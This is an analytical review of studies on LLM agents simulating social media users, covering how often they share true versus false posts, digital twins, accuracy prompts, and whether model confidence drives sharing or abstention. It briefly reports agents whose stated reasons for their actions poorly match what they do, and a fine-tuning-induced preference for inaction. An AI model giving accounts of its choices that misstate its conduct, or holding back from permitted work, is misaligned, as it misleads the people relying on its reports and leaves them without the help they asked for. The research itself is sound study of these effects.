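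An agent that shared only what it could confirm would not share news from after its training data ended, even from a reputable outlet. To the extent that MOSAIC's true posts were such news, their 153 shares count against the strictest form of the confidence explanation. Its defenders could reply that a model can be confident in a report without knowing about the event. It may judge a report about a budget vote likely to be true because such votes happen often and the report resembles many accurate ones. That is a reasonable way to estimate a probability, but it makes the explanation harder to distinguish from a simple tendency to share posts written in the style of mainstream news.

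Writing style alone could produce this result. If agents prefer posts that sound like a newspaper to posts that sound like a rumour, they would share more of MOSAIC's true posts than its false ones without judging which were true. They would also be easy to fool with a false story written like a news agency report, and would ignore a worried parent's accurate warning if it sounded like a rumour.

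Matched pairs would deal with most of this. Researchers could show some agents a post saying that the council tests the water on Tuesdays, and show others the same post with Thursdays instead. The two versions have the same source, style and date, and because Millbrook is invented, no model has read about it. If agents share both versions equally often, they can't tell which is true, and their overall rate of sharing shows how they treat claims they can't verify. Researchers could then use posts about real events to measure how much that rate changes when the model has relevant knowledge. MOSAIC didn't test matched pairs or make this comparison with real events.

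### What the agents said about their choices

In a separate run that gave agents more actions to choose from, Liu and colleagues found that the reasons agents gave for their actions were a poor match for what they then did. An agent's statement that it avoids doubtful news is therefore weak evidence that doubt determines what it shares, or even that it shares little doubtful news.

People who say they care about accuracy share false stories too. A model's reason and its action are both generated text, and training can make the model good at producing responsible-sounding reasons without having the same effect on the actions it picks from a list. A reader who saw only the reasons would probably overestimate how cautious the agents were.

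Sharing was the most common action in that run. Flags made up about a quarter of the roughly 4,600 actions, and shares outnumbered flags, so the agents must have shared posts more than 1,100 times, compared with 157 times across the three unmoderated runs. The runs may have differed in size and in other ways, and more shares doesn't mean a larger proportion of false ones. But since the agents were in the same simulator, the low volume of sharing in the unmoderated runs can't be a fixed trait of LLM agents, whatever the reason for the gap between true and false posts.

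## Do agents share less than people who are shown the same posts?

Direct comparisons don't show that agents generally share less than people. When Liu and colleagues showed the same 30 posts to 204 people and 204 matching agents, the people shared slightly more. But in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 1,003 people and their simulated counterparts rated how willing they were to share the same headlines, and the simulated people gave higher ratings. They favoured true headlines over false ones only after being asked about accuracy.

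It is easy to confuse the claims that agents share less of everything, that they share less falsehood, and that they discern better. Discernment is the gap between the percentage of true posts shared and the percentage of false posts shared. Suppose people share 20% of the true posts they see and 15% of the false ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. An agent that shares 4% of the true posts and 3% of the false ones shares less of everything, including falsehood, but its gap is only 1 point. An agent that shares 40% of the true posts and 20% of the false ones spreads more falsehood than people do, but its gap is 20 points.

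### MOSAIC's matched study

Liu and colleagues' simulation had no human participants, but they also surveyed 204 people in the US, recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each person answered questions about their background, values and habits, and the researchers turned the answers into a persona for an agent running on GPT-4o. The people and the agents then saw the same 30 posts, three of which were false, and could like, dislike, comment on or share each one.

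On average, each post got 0.80 more shares from people than from agents (p = 0.04, meaning a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the two groups shared equally). People also gave 2.17 more likes per post, and agents wrote 1.87 more comments, but both differences could easily be due to chance. With three kinds of engagement to test, there is about an 11% chance that at least one would reach p = 0.04 by luck.

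Even if the difference in sharing is real, it is tiny. If everyone saw every post, a difference of 0.80 shares per post is 0.4 percentage points in the sharing rate, or about 24 shares in 6,120 decisions. A single participant who shared 24 of the 30 posts could account for all of it.

Liu and colleagues did not report this comparison separately for true and false posts, so it can't show that the agents were wary of falsehood. The average gap of 0.80 could arise if people shared each false post eight more times than the agents did, and true posts equally often. It could also arise if people shared each true post about 0.9 more times, with no difference for false posts.

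### A thousand people and their digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that receives detailed information about a real person and answers questions as that person. Peng and colleagues built theirs with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and gave it each person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They ran 19 studies on the people and their twins. One repeated an experiment on accuracy prompts by Pennycook and colleagues, but used entertainment news instead of political news.

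Everyone rated how likely they would be to share each of 16 headlines, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely). Eight were true, such as a BBC News item about Spotify playlists for dogs left home alone, and eight were false, such as a Reddit item about a newly discovered singing spider. A control group rated only these headlines. Other groups first rated how funny an unrelated headline was, rated the accuracy of two unrelated headlines, or said whether it is important to share only accurate and unbiased content. Each twin was in the same group as its person.

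The averages below follow from the regression coefficients that Peng and colleagues published, and rounding may put them off by a few hundredths.

| What came before the headlines | People, true | People, false | Twins, true | Twins, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.79 | 2.82 | 3.12 | 3.14 |
| Rating how funny a headline was | 2.78 | 2.95 | 3.39 | 3.35 |
| Rating the accuracy of two headlines | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.39 | 2.79 |
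| A question about the importance of accuracy | 2.50 | 2.50 | 3.04 | 2.62 |

Without a prompt, the twins rated both true and false headlines about 0.3 points higher than the people did, and neither group favoured the true ones. If the twins were conservative about sharing by default, their ratings should have been lower than the people's.

A higher average rating doesn't necessarily mean more sharing, though. Someone who rates nine headlines 1 and one headline 6 averages only 1.5, but would probably share the one rated 6. A twin that rates all ten headlines 3 averages twice as much and might share none. The actual ratings somewhat resembled this example, with many people choosing the lowest option and the twins' ratings clustering around the middle.

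Peng and colleagues also counted how many ratings fell on the "likely" side of the scale, excluding anyone who said they would never consider sharing such news. In the control group, 45% of the remaining people's ratings of false headlines were on the likely side, compared with 53% of the twins'. Judging by the number of ratings, however, this analysis kept about 604 people and only 451 twins. If those excluded would share nothing, the share of all false-headline ratings on the likely side falls to roughly 27% for people and 24% for twins. So twins were less likely than people to say they would ever consider sharing such news, but the twins who would consider it were more willing than their human counterparts to share a particular false headline.

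### What the accuracy prompts changed

Neither prompt improved the people's discernment between true and false headlines. The question about the importance of accuracy made them less willing to share, but by the same 0.3 points for both kinds. By contrast, in the study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, asking people about accuracy reduced the sharing of false claims more than that of true ones.

The twins responded as earlier research on people would predict. After rating the accuracy of two headlines, they rated their willingness to share true headlines 0.6 points higher than false ones. About half of that gap came from greater willingness to share true headlines. Their ratings for false headlines fell only to 2.79, nearly the same as the people's 2.78. So the twins distinguished true headlines from false ones better than the people did, but were no more reluctant to share the false ones.

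The twins evidently had information that distinguished true headlines from false ones, because they used it when prompted. The sources alone would have been enough to tell them apart, since the true headlines all came with sources such as the BBC and *The Economist*, and the false ones all came with sources such as Reddit and the *National Enquirer*. But without a prompt, this information made no difference to what the twins said they would share.

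The unprompted twins were as willing to share false but harmless stories, such as one about a singing spider, as true ones. This is a problem for the idea that agents share only what they are confident of, because an agent that filters by confidence should not share a doubtful story even if it is harmless. One could reply that the true headlines sounded just as unlikely, since one was about a man asking a judge for a sword fight with his ex-wife. But then the twins must not have considered the source when judging whether a headline was true until something drew their attention to accuracy.

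### Why the prompts worked on the twins

Peng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy entertaining news and share it partly to bond with others, so a reminder about accuracy does little to change what they share. The twins get no such enjoyment. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure people's motives, and how a language model completes a survey offers another explanation.

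Each twin received its whole survey in a single prompt. Every version asked how important accuracy is, but most groups got that question after the headlines, so for the twins the reminder mostly changed the order of the questions. Once a twin has written that accuracy is important, ratings that favour true headlines follow more naturally, whereas a person can agree that accuracy is important and still share a story because it is funny.

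The model may also have learned the expected result. Pennycook and colleagues published their experiment in 2021, early enough for accounts of it to be in GPT-4.1's training data. Some support for this suspicion comes from another of the 19 studies, which tested the default effect, the tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected. In a well-known scenario about organ donation, the twins showed a strong default effect, consistent with the famous result, while the people in the study showed none. In a less familiar scenario about green energy, the people showed the effect and the twins didn't.

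A separate study of 300 people and their twins looked at what each group relies on when sharing. Participants rated 18 made-up combinations of headline, source, type of content, political slant and number of likes. All the headlines came from true stories, so this study didn't measure discernment either. The choice of headline moved people's ratings by 1.90 points on a 7-point scale and the twins' by 1.18. The number of likes moved people's ratings by 0.39 points and the twins' by 0.99. Nearly every twin preferred an article with 2,000 likes to one with 20, while people were almost evenly divided. But when asked directly, the twins rated likes as the least important of the five features.

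The twins also preferred trustworthy sources in 69% of comparisons, against 46% for people. This preference isn't necessarily caution, because an agent that relies on the source and the like count can avoid sharing a false post when it is obscure but share it when it is popular.

### Belief and sharing in three surveys

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used language models to answer as real respondents from three surveys, based on the respondents' profiles. The models included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Separate prompts covered whether the respondent would believe a claim and whether they would share it. All 13 claims were false, so the results cannot show how well the models distinguish true claims from false ones.

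The last two columns below give the rank correlation between belief and sharing. A value of 1 would mean that respondents are in the same order whether ranked by how much they believe the claims or by how willing they are to share them.

| Survey | People | Average belief | Average willingness to share | Correlation, people | Correlation, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, US, 2023 | 486 | 2.14 on a scale of 1 to 7 | 2.18 on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.61 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
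| Climate, US, 2025 | 377 | 50% agreed | 23% likely to share | 0.42 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea, 2020 | 708 | 1.97 on a scale of 1 to 4 | 1.27 on a scale of 1 to 3 | 0.34 | 0.74 to 0.77 |

Choi and colleagues report how far each model's distribution of answers was from the people's, but not the direction of the difference or the models' averages. The distances still limit how much the averages can differ. For sharing the climate claims, GPT-5.1's distance was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Choi and colleagues calculated it in the usual way, the model's average was within about 4 percentage points of the people's 23%, so it was about as willing as people to share false claims when playing a survey respondent. A model that shared nothing would have a distance of 0.23. Grok 4.1 Fast's distance was 0.22, so it may have shared either almost none of the claims or nearly twice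 as many as people did.

The clearer difference was that sharing followed belief more closely in the models' answers than in people's. People agreed with the climate claims in half of their answers, but said they would share them in fewer than a quarter. People keep quiet about much of what they believe, and they sometimes share things they doubt. In the models' answers, someone who believed a claim more than others did was almost always more willing to share it.

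Part of this contrast may come from the analysis. Choi and colleagues averaged all the models' answers for each respondent before calculating the correlations, which reduces random variation. Each real person answered only once, so their answers kept that variation. A fairer comparison would use one model's answers at a time, and would probably give somewhat lower correlations for the models.

The same caution applies to how predictable the answers were. The respondents' profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in people's answers, but 58% to 87% of the variation in the models' answers. The models gave too much weight to trust in science, political leaning and social media use. They made almost no use of information about the respondent's friends and other contacts, even though it helped predict what real people believed and shared. For example, a model simulating a conservative who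 distrusts scientists but whose three closest friends are nurses would answer mostly from the person's politics and distrust, and would barely take the friends into account.

Choi and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning often mentioned the overweighted features, and that passages from an openly available training corpus often linked some of those features to misinformation. They present this analysis as exploratory and do not claim that the training data caused the distortion. The models were also poor at identifying which people would share. The correlation between the models' averaged answers and real respondents' willingness to share was 0.28 for health, 0.15 for climate and 0.02 for South Korean politics.

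### Less sharing, less falsehood or better discernment?

The evidence that agents share less overall than people is weak. It consists mainly of the 0.4-point gap in MOSAIC's matched study, and the digital twins' higher ratings suggest the opposite. None of these comparisons shows that agents share less false content than people who see the same items. Good evidence of better discernment exists only for GPT-4.1's twins, with entertainment news, after an accuracy prompt.

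MOSAIC's agents did show discernment without such a prompt, but many of the false posts may have been hoaxes that the model could recognise. The simulation also shows that one of the three claims can hold without the others. In the unmoderated run, GPT-4o agents averaged 0.19 shares per true post and 0.04 per false one. In the run with a third-party fact-checker, the averages were 1.86 and 0.69. The gap in favour of true posts was larger in the fact-checked run, so those agents would look more careful if judged by the gap alone, even though they shared more posts of both kinds, including far more false ones.

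### What this does to simulated tests of moderation

Researchers often use agents to try out content moderation before anyone tests it on real users. If the agents are already too careful, they share little false content for a policy to stop. In MOSAIC's unmoderated run, even a perfect policy could have prevented only two shares by GPT-4o's agents.

The way posts spread makes this worse. Suppose that among real users each share of a false post leads to 0.9 further shares on average, so the average cascade contains 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 posts. A warning label that makes every user 20% less likely to share lowers 0.9 to 0.72, and the average cascade shrinks to about 3.6 posts, a reduction of 64%. If each share by an agent leads to only 0.2 further shares, the same label lowers this to 0.16, and the average cascade shrinks from 1.25 posts to 1.19, a reduction of 5%. The simulation therefore makes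 the label look almost useless, even though it reduces the chance of sharing by 20% in both cases.

Agents can also make a policy look better than it is. A platform that tested accuracy prompts on Peng and colleagues' twins would conclude that the prompts improve the sharing of entertainment news, although the prompts did not improve the discernment of the people those twins represented. If agents' sharing follows belief too closely, a correction that changes their beliefs will probably reduce their sharing more than people's. These errors won't reliably cancel out, and a researcher with no human data can't tell which is larger.

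### Do the proposed remedies work?

The most basic remedy is to compare agents with people on the same task before relying on them. The choice of measure matters. Across their 19 studies, Peng and colleagues scored the twins' accuracy at 0.748, where 1 would mean that every twin gave exactly its person's answer. Random answers scored 0.629, and GPT-4.1 with no information about the person scored nearly as high as the twins, at 0.734. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20. For research on misinformation, the comparison should also report true and false items separately, which MOSAIC's matched study did not do.

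Calibration goes a step further and adjusts the agents' answers to match a sample of human ones. In its simplest version, a researcher in the headline experiment might subtract 0.32 points from all the twins' ratings, because the unprompted twins rated headlines that much too high. That would correct the control group's average, but in the group that rated accuracy first, the twins' average for false headlines would drop from 2.79, almost the same as the people's 2.78, to 2.47. The twins' gap between true and false headlines would also stay at 0.6 points, although people had almost none. Calibrating the baseline doesn't correct the agents' response to an intervention, which is usually what the researcher wants to know.

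Richer profiles have helped in some cases. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models predict whether particular people would judge a claim true or false. This task concerns belief, not sharing, but simulating either requires reproducing people's mistakes. Giving the models only a demographic label, such as the person's age group, made predictions worse than giving them nothing. Adding beliefs typical of that group, taken from the World Values Survey, raised accuracy from 56.8% to 65.6% on a dataset of 318 people, and from 88.9% to 90.9% on another of 409. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Borah and colleagues reported results for whichever type of belief worked best.

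They had more success with fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of data. They first trained a small added component to predict how demographic groups answer survey questions, then trained another on people's judgments of claims. With Qwen2.5-14B, this two-stage method reached 92.4% accuracy on a further set of participants, compared with 72.0% for ordinary one-stage fine-tuning. The improvement was much smaller on held-out data from the original two datasets, from 76.0% to 79.2%. Borah and colleagues note that the further test used claims selected for reliability, which may partly explain the higher score.

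A model can also predict people's judgments with high accuracy without reproducing any of their mistakes. If people judge 80% of claims correctly, a model that always gives the factually correct answer will match 80% of their judgments. To find out whether it can stand in for people who fall for misinformation, researchers would have to look at the 20% of claims that people misjudge.

Fine-tuning helped the digital twins less. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their participants' earlier answers, but this version did no better overall than the ordinary model. They also tried Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. It was more accurate than the original Llama model but less accurate than GPT-4.1. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't improve the overall results either.

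Researchers who can recruit a couple of hundred people for their experiment may learn at least as much from them as from a thousand twins. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on some participants' real answers to each question and had it predict everyone else's. With answers from about 75 people, the model was as accurate as the twins. With about 180, it also matched the twins at predicting who would give higher or lower answers than others.

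## Can a model's confidence decide whether it shares?

When a model can decline to answer a quiz question, its confidence strongly affects whether it answers. The main evidence is a four-phase experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). This makes it plausible that confidence also affects what agents share, as Liu and colleagues guessed. But the models in the experiment were judging their own answers to factual questions, whereas an agent on a social network has to judge other people's claims, often about events it knows nothing about.

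### The quiz in four phases

The experiment used 1,000 difficult factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each with four possible answers. In the first phase, the models had to pick one, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen answer. These probabilities were usually far too high, so the researchers used another 1,000 questions to adjust them to roughly match its accuracy. The models could not abstain in this phase, so their measured confidence could not simply reflect a decision to abstain.

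In the second phase, the same questions included a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1%, a small gain for so many abstentions. Compared with the first phase, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. An agent that treated posts this way would hold back a lot of true news.

Confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty of the question, its wording, or how easily the researchers could find relevant text on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to abstain or answer when its confidence was about 77%. Around that point, the chance of abstaining fell gradually, by about 12 percentage points for every 10 points of added confidence.

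A correlation like this could arise because something else affects both confidence and abstention. In the third phase, the researchers therefore changed the confidence signal directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google whose internal activity they could edit. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it barely did, averaged its internal activity for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Then they added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the largest shift towards low confidence, 7.0% with the largest shift towards high confidence, and about 28% with no shift. They estimated that 67% of the effect came from the change in confidence and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice.

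The 67% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers defined the change in confidence as the rise in the probability of the best answer minus the rise in the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always picked its most likely option, so lowering the probability of abstention is almost the same as making the model abstain less. The result shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but it doesn't fully separate doubt about the answer from readiness to abstain.

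The fourth phase avoids this problem by changing the rule instead of the confidence. The researchers told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, and varied that threshold from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase mattered about as much as the instruction did. But it didn't follow the instruction exactly. When the threshold was only 46%, it abstained half the time on questions where its confidence was 80%. Telling agents to share only what they are 90% sure of would probably make them share less, but their actual threshold might not be 90%.

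### How solid is the 77%?

The second-phase prompt encouraged abstention. It said that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o's threshold may well be lower without that advice.

Other models given the same prompt abstained at different rates, from 27% for Gemma to 82% for DeepSeek. Llama 3.1 70B abstained only 4% of the time, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis. Their finding that confidence guides abstention in every model therefore covers only models that abstained often enough to study. The wording of the instructions also mattered in the fourth phase. Gemma hardly ever abstained under the first version, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that worked.

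The 77% figure is also uncertain. It comes from a statistical fit that includes each question's difficulty, whereas the published coefficients for confidence alone put the even point at 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. Difficulty added little to the predictions, so it is odd that including it moves the even point by about 20 percentage points.

No one would find the 77% threshold by looking at GPT-4o's raw probabilities, because the correction divides the scores behind them by 4.1. If the other three answers are equally likely, a corrected confidence of 77% corresponds to a raw probability of more than 99.9%. Nearly everything would pass a 77% threshold applied to the raw probabilities.

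### Applying the rule to posts

Suppose an agent treats sharing a post as GPT-4o treated answering a question. This is only an illustration, since the numbers come from a quiz. The chance that it shares a claim is then

P(share) = 1/(1 + exp(−(c − T)/s))

where c is its confidence in the claim, T is its sharing threshold, and exp is the exponential function. The softness s determines how gradually sharing rises around the threshold. GPT-4o's results suggest T = 0.77 and s = 0.205. The table shows the share rates that follow, along with those for a stricter agent and for the lower estimate of GPT-4o's threshold.

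| Confidence in the claim | T = 0.77 | T = 0.90 | T = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 22% |

An agent that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to true posts and 0.3 to false ones shares 65% of the true posts and 9% of the false ones. If it can't tell them apart and assigns 0.5 to them all, it shares 21% of each, and no threshold will improve its discernment. In either case, raising the threshold reduces sharing of true posts as well as false ones.

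Raising the threshold reduces the number of false posts shared by a somewhat larger proportion than the number of true ones, but the improvement is small. Suppose a feed has 100 posts at each of the three confidence levels, and the agent is perfectly calibrated, so 90, 50 and 30 of them are true. With a threshold of 0.77, it shares about 96 posts, of which 25% are false. With a threshold of 0.9, it shares about 67, of which 22% are false. The higher threshold lowers the false portion by 3 percentage points, but the agent also shares over a quarter fewer true posts.

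The rule alone can't explain why MOSAIC's agents shared so little. GPT-4o's agents shared at most one post for every 23 turns. Even if each turn had offered only one post, held with a confidence of 0.9, a rate that low would require a threshold of about 1.53, and confidence can't exceed 1. Most posts must have gone unshared for other reasons, such as lack of interest or a low position in the feed.

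Confidence could still explain why the agents shared true news more than false news. GPT-4o's agents were about four times as willing to share true posts as false ones. If those other reasons affected both kinds equally, a confidence threshold of 0.77 would produce this ratio when the agents' confidence was 0.9 for true posts and 0.43 for false ones. Other pairs of values fit equally well, and nobody recorded the agents' actual confidence.

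### Where a threshold could come from

A threshold makes sense if mistakes do harm. Suppose an agent gains B by sharing a true claim, loses C by sharing a false one, and gains nothing by not sharing. If its confidence is c, it expects to gain cB − (1 − c)C by sharing. This is positive when c is greater than C/(B + C), so the best threshold is T = C/(B + C). GPT-4o's threshold of 0.77 corresponds to B = 1 and C = 3.35, so it abstained as if a wrong answer were a little over three times as bad as a right answer was good.

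The same sum for the other models gives quite different costs.

| Model | Abstained | Even point | Implied cost of an error, if a right answer is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 3.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.6 |

Kumaran and colleagues also suspect that the models differ in how they weigh errors against unnecessary abstentions, but leave open whether training is the reason. DeepSeek abstained more than GPT-4o in their experiment, and a DeepSeek model also shared less than GPT-4o in MOSAIC. This may be a coincidence, since the comparison involves only two models.

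The usual way of scoring AI systems should lower the threshold. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats a point by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". This makes C zero, and therefore T zero, so a model trained to do well on such tests should always guess. If a model still has a high threshold, something else must have raised it, such as a cautious prompt or safety training.

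People on social media have another reason to share, because a post can bring them attention whether or not it is true. If this reward is E, sharing brings B + E when the claim is true and E − C when it is false, and the threshold falls to (C − E)/(B + C). With E = 2, it drops from 0.77 to 0.31. Someone with that threshold shares 95% of the claims they hold with 0.9 confidence, 72% of those at 0.5 and 49% of those at 0.3.

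This is one way to picture how people amplify doubtful claims, but it doesn't yet reproduce the Twitter result, because the person still shares a claim more often the more they believe it. False posts have to attract more attention than true ones to spread further, and they might if they are more novel. Suppose the person is 0.5 confident in a false post that brings an attention reward of 2, and 0.9 confident in a dull true post that brings none. They share the false post 72% of the time and the true one 65%.

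Choi and colleagues cite a study by Pennycook and Rand (2021) in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. A reward from attention would explain this, although a soft threshold would let some doubtful claims through even without that reward. An LLM agent gets nothing from attention, but its prompt or persona may lead it to act as if it did. Otherwise, its threshold for sharing could stay high even when the prospect of attention would lower a person's.

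### From quiz answers to other people's news

In the quiz, each model judged an answer it had just given, but claims in a feed come from someone else, which seems to lower a model's confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes an experiment in which six open models were shown a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared as the model's own message in one version and as the user's in the other. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

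If GPT-4o has a similar bias, its confidence in a claim might fall from 0.9 when the claim is its own answer to about 0.74 when it is someone else's post, and its chance of sharing the claim would fall from 65% to 47%. An agent would then be more cautious when judging posts in a feed than when answering questions itself. Its confidence in the posts might also be better calibrated, since the models' confidence in the user's answers was closer to those answers' actual accuracy.

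However, a plausible claim can also lead a model to agree with it. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking on Chinese misinformation, 57% of the models' explanations shifted to fit a claim after the researchers reworded it. Someone might therefore get agents to share a false story just by phrasing it well.

Recent events are a bigger problem than the quiz questions, whose answers were established facts and always among the options. A model without a search tool should be unsure about this morning's news, but the models in *CANDY* acknowledged their knowledge cutoff less than 30% of the time on average. When they checked breaking news, many imitated the tone and structure of news reports but got the facts wrong. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested models on claims in many languages, including some newer than their training data, and found them weakest on factual statements and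 on languages with less training data. Models with search tools can look up many such claims, but there may be nothing to find in the first hour of a rumour.

Even a well-calibrated model has to assign some probability to news it can't check. In MOSAIC, nine out of ten news posts were true. If an agent had only this base rate to go on, its calibrated confidence in every post would be 0.9, and with a threshold of 0.77 it would share 65% of the true posts and 65% of the false ones. An agent that gave each post a 50% chance of being true would share 21% of each. So a confidence threshold makes an agent cautious about unverified news only if the agent starts out sceptical of it.

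An agent that is 0.9 confident in two claims is equally likely to share either one, even if one is true and the other false. If its confidence in the Millbrook post about lead in the school water is 0.55, it shares the post only 25% of the time, even if the water does contain lead.

### What stated confidence measures

A model's stated confidence can also differ from the probability it assigns. If the same agent says it is 80% sure of the lead post, the sharing rate calculated from that figure is 54% instead of 25%.

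In the four-phase experiment, each kind of confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other. This is surprising because stated confidence was the worse predictor of whether the answer was right. Kumaran, who led the study, then used a task closer to sharing. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it chose between showing the answer to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know".

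One way to test how well confidence tracks accuracy is to pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random and guess that the one with higher confidence is right. For four models that answered without reasoning first, this guess would be correct 62% to 80% of the time with the probability-based measure, but only 53% to 65% of the time with confidence stated in words, where chance is 50%. Across eight models and several versions of the task, stated confidence scored 16 points higher on average at predicting which answers the model would later show to the user than at predicting which were correct. The pattern also held for models that reason before answering.

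Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence partly reflects its readiness to stand behind an answer. In Gemma 4, internal activity just after an answer predicted whether the model would later stand behind it with a score of 94%, even though the model had not yet seen the prompt offering that choice. The same activity predicted whether the answer was correct with a score of only about 66%.

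If this holds for posts, an agent's statement that it is 80% sure of a story may mostly indicate that it would share the story. Stated confidence could then predict sharing very well without showing that doubts about truth make agents share less. The follow-up also repeated the task without the cautionary advice in the prompt, and the models abstained less overall, so the wording probably caused part of the abstention in the original quiz.

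### Confidence after post-training

Most models that run agents have been through post-training, which often makes their confidence less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of their six models on multiple-choice questions. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raised calibration error by 13.1 points, or by 15.8 points when the questions were in the usual chat format. For Gemma 3 27B, the model from the steering experiment, the error rose from about 10% to 25%.

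Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found much the same for questions without a list of options. They had each model answer each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the proportion of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated as long as they answered without reasoning first. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

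According to one explanation, if a base model gives each of a set of answers a probability of 70% but only 60% of them are right, it could predict its training text better by lowering that probability. Training on text prediction therefore tends to remove such mismatches, provided the model can predict early on what its answer is likely to be. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers instead of accurate probabilities, so it doesn't correct the mismatch.

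The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the type of training, and some types improve it. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took a version of Qwen3-4B that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it further on examples of correct answers. Its calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Further reinforcement learning on the same tasks made its confidence less reliable, as did training it to prefer the better of two answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training aimed at calibration reduced overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

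How useful a model's confidence is also depends on when researchers measure it. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before it began to reason tended to be higher for problems it went on to get wrong. Confidence measured over its whole reasoning was informative enough to improve the choice between its answers. An agent that picks posts from a long feed without reasoning about each one may be relying on the less informative kind, though mathematics problems are very different from news.

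Under the threshold rule, overconfidence makes an agent share more. Suppose post-training leads the agent to assign 0.9 confidence to the claims that deserve 0.5. In the earlier feed of 300 posts, it would then share about 140 posts instead of 96, and the number of false ones would nearly double, from about 24 to 46. So if post-training does make agents share less, it probably does so by raising their threshold or in some other way, rather than by making them less confident.

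However, Xie and colleagues found that the overconfident models' confidence tended to shift towards both extremes. If confidence in one claim moves from 0.7 to 0.98 and in another from 0.3 to 0.05, the agent's chance of sharing the first rises from 42% to 74%, and its chance of sharing the second falls from 9% to 3%. The agent would appear to have better judgment without being any better at telling which claims are true. It would also be more likely to share the false claims whose confidence had risen to 0.98.

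### Measuring confidence post by post

An experiment could settle much of this by measuring a model's confidence in each post and testing whether that predicts what its agents share. Researchers would first ask the model about every claim in a separate session that does not mention sharing. They would record the probability it assigns to the claim and its stated confidence, and correct the probability using claims they already know to be true or false. Then they would put the same posts into a simulated feed, in random positions and under a single prompt, and log which agents saw which posts.

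The posts should include matched pairs about an invented town like Millbrook, real news from before and after the end of the training data, and false claims that sound convincing. If confidence explains the restraint, agents would share true and false posts equally often when they are equally confident in them. If they still share fewer of the false ones, they must be responding to something else, such as the source or the subject. The comparison should also include alarming and harmless claims that the agents are equally confident in, to test whether they hold back because they doubt a claim or because they are reluctant to alarm people.

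Agents share so rarely that the experiment would need a lot of data. If they share 1% of the posts they see, 500 shares would take about 50,000 views. Asking for a decision on each post separately would produce more shares, but it would draw the agents' attention to posts they would otherwise have skipped.

A correlation between confidence and sharing would not show that confidence causes sharing. To test that, researchers could show every agent the same lead post and give some a laboratory report confirming the lead, others a report ruling it out, and the rest a report about something else. They could also repeat the steering experiment on an open model, using a confidence signal taken from true-or-false questions with no option to abstain or share. If strengthening that signal made agents share more of the claims they had doubted, and weakening it made them share less, that would be strong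 evidence that confidence affects sharing.

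## Does safety and helpfulness training make agents hold back?

Post-training probably makes some models more reluctant to act, but the best evidence is about moral dilemmas rather than sharing. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with and without chatbot fine-tuning and concluded that the fine-tuning had probably caused a strong preference for inaction. This preference could help explain why MOSAIC's agents shared so little. It doesn't by itself explain why they shared true posts more often than false ones, because an agent can ignore either kind equally easily.

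### From writing to sharing

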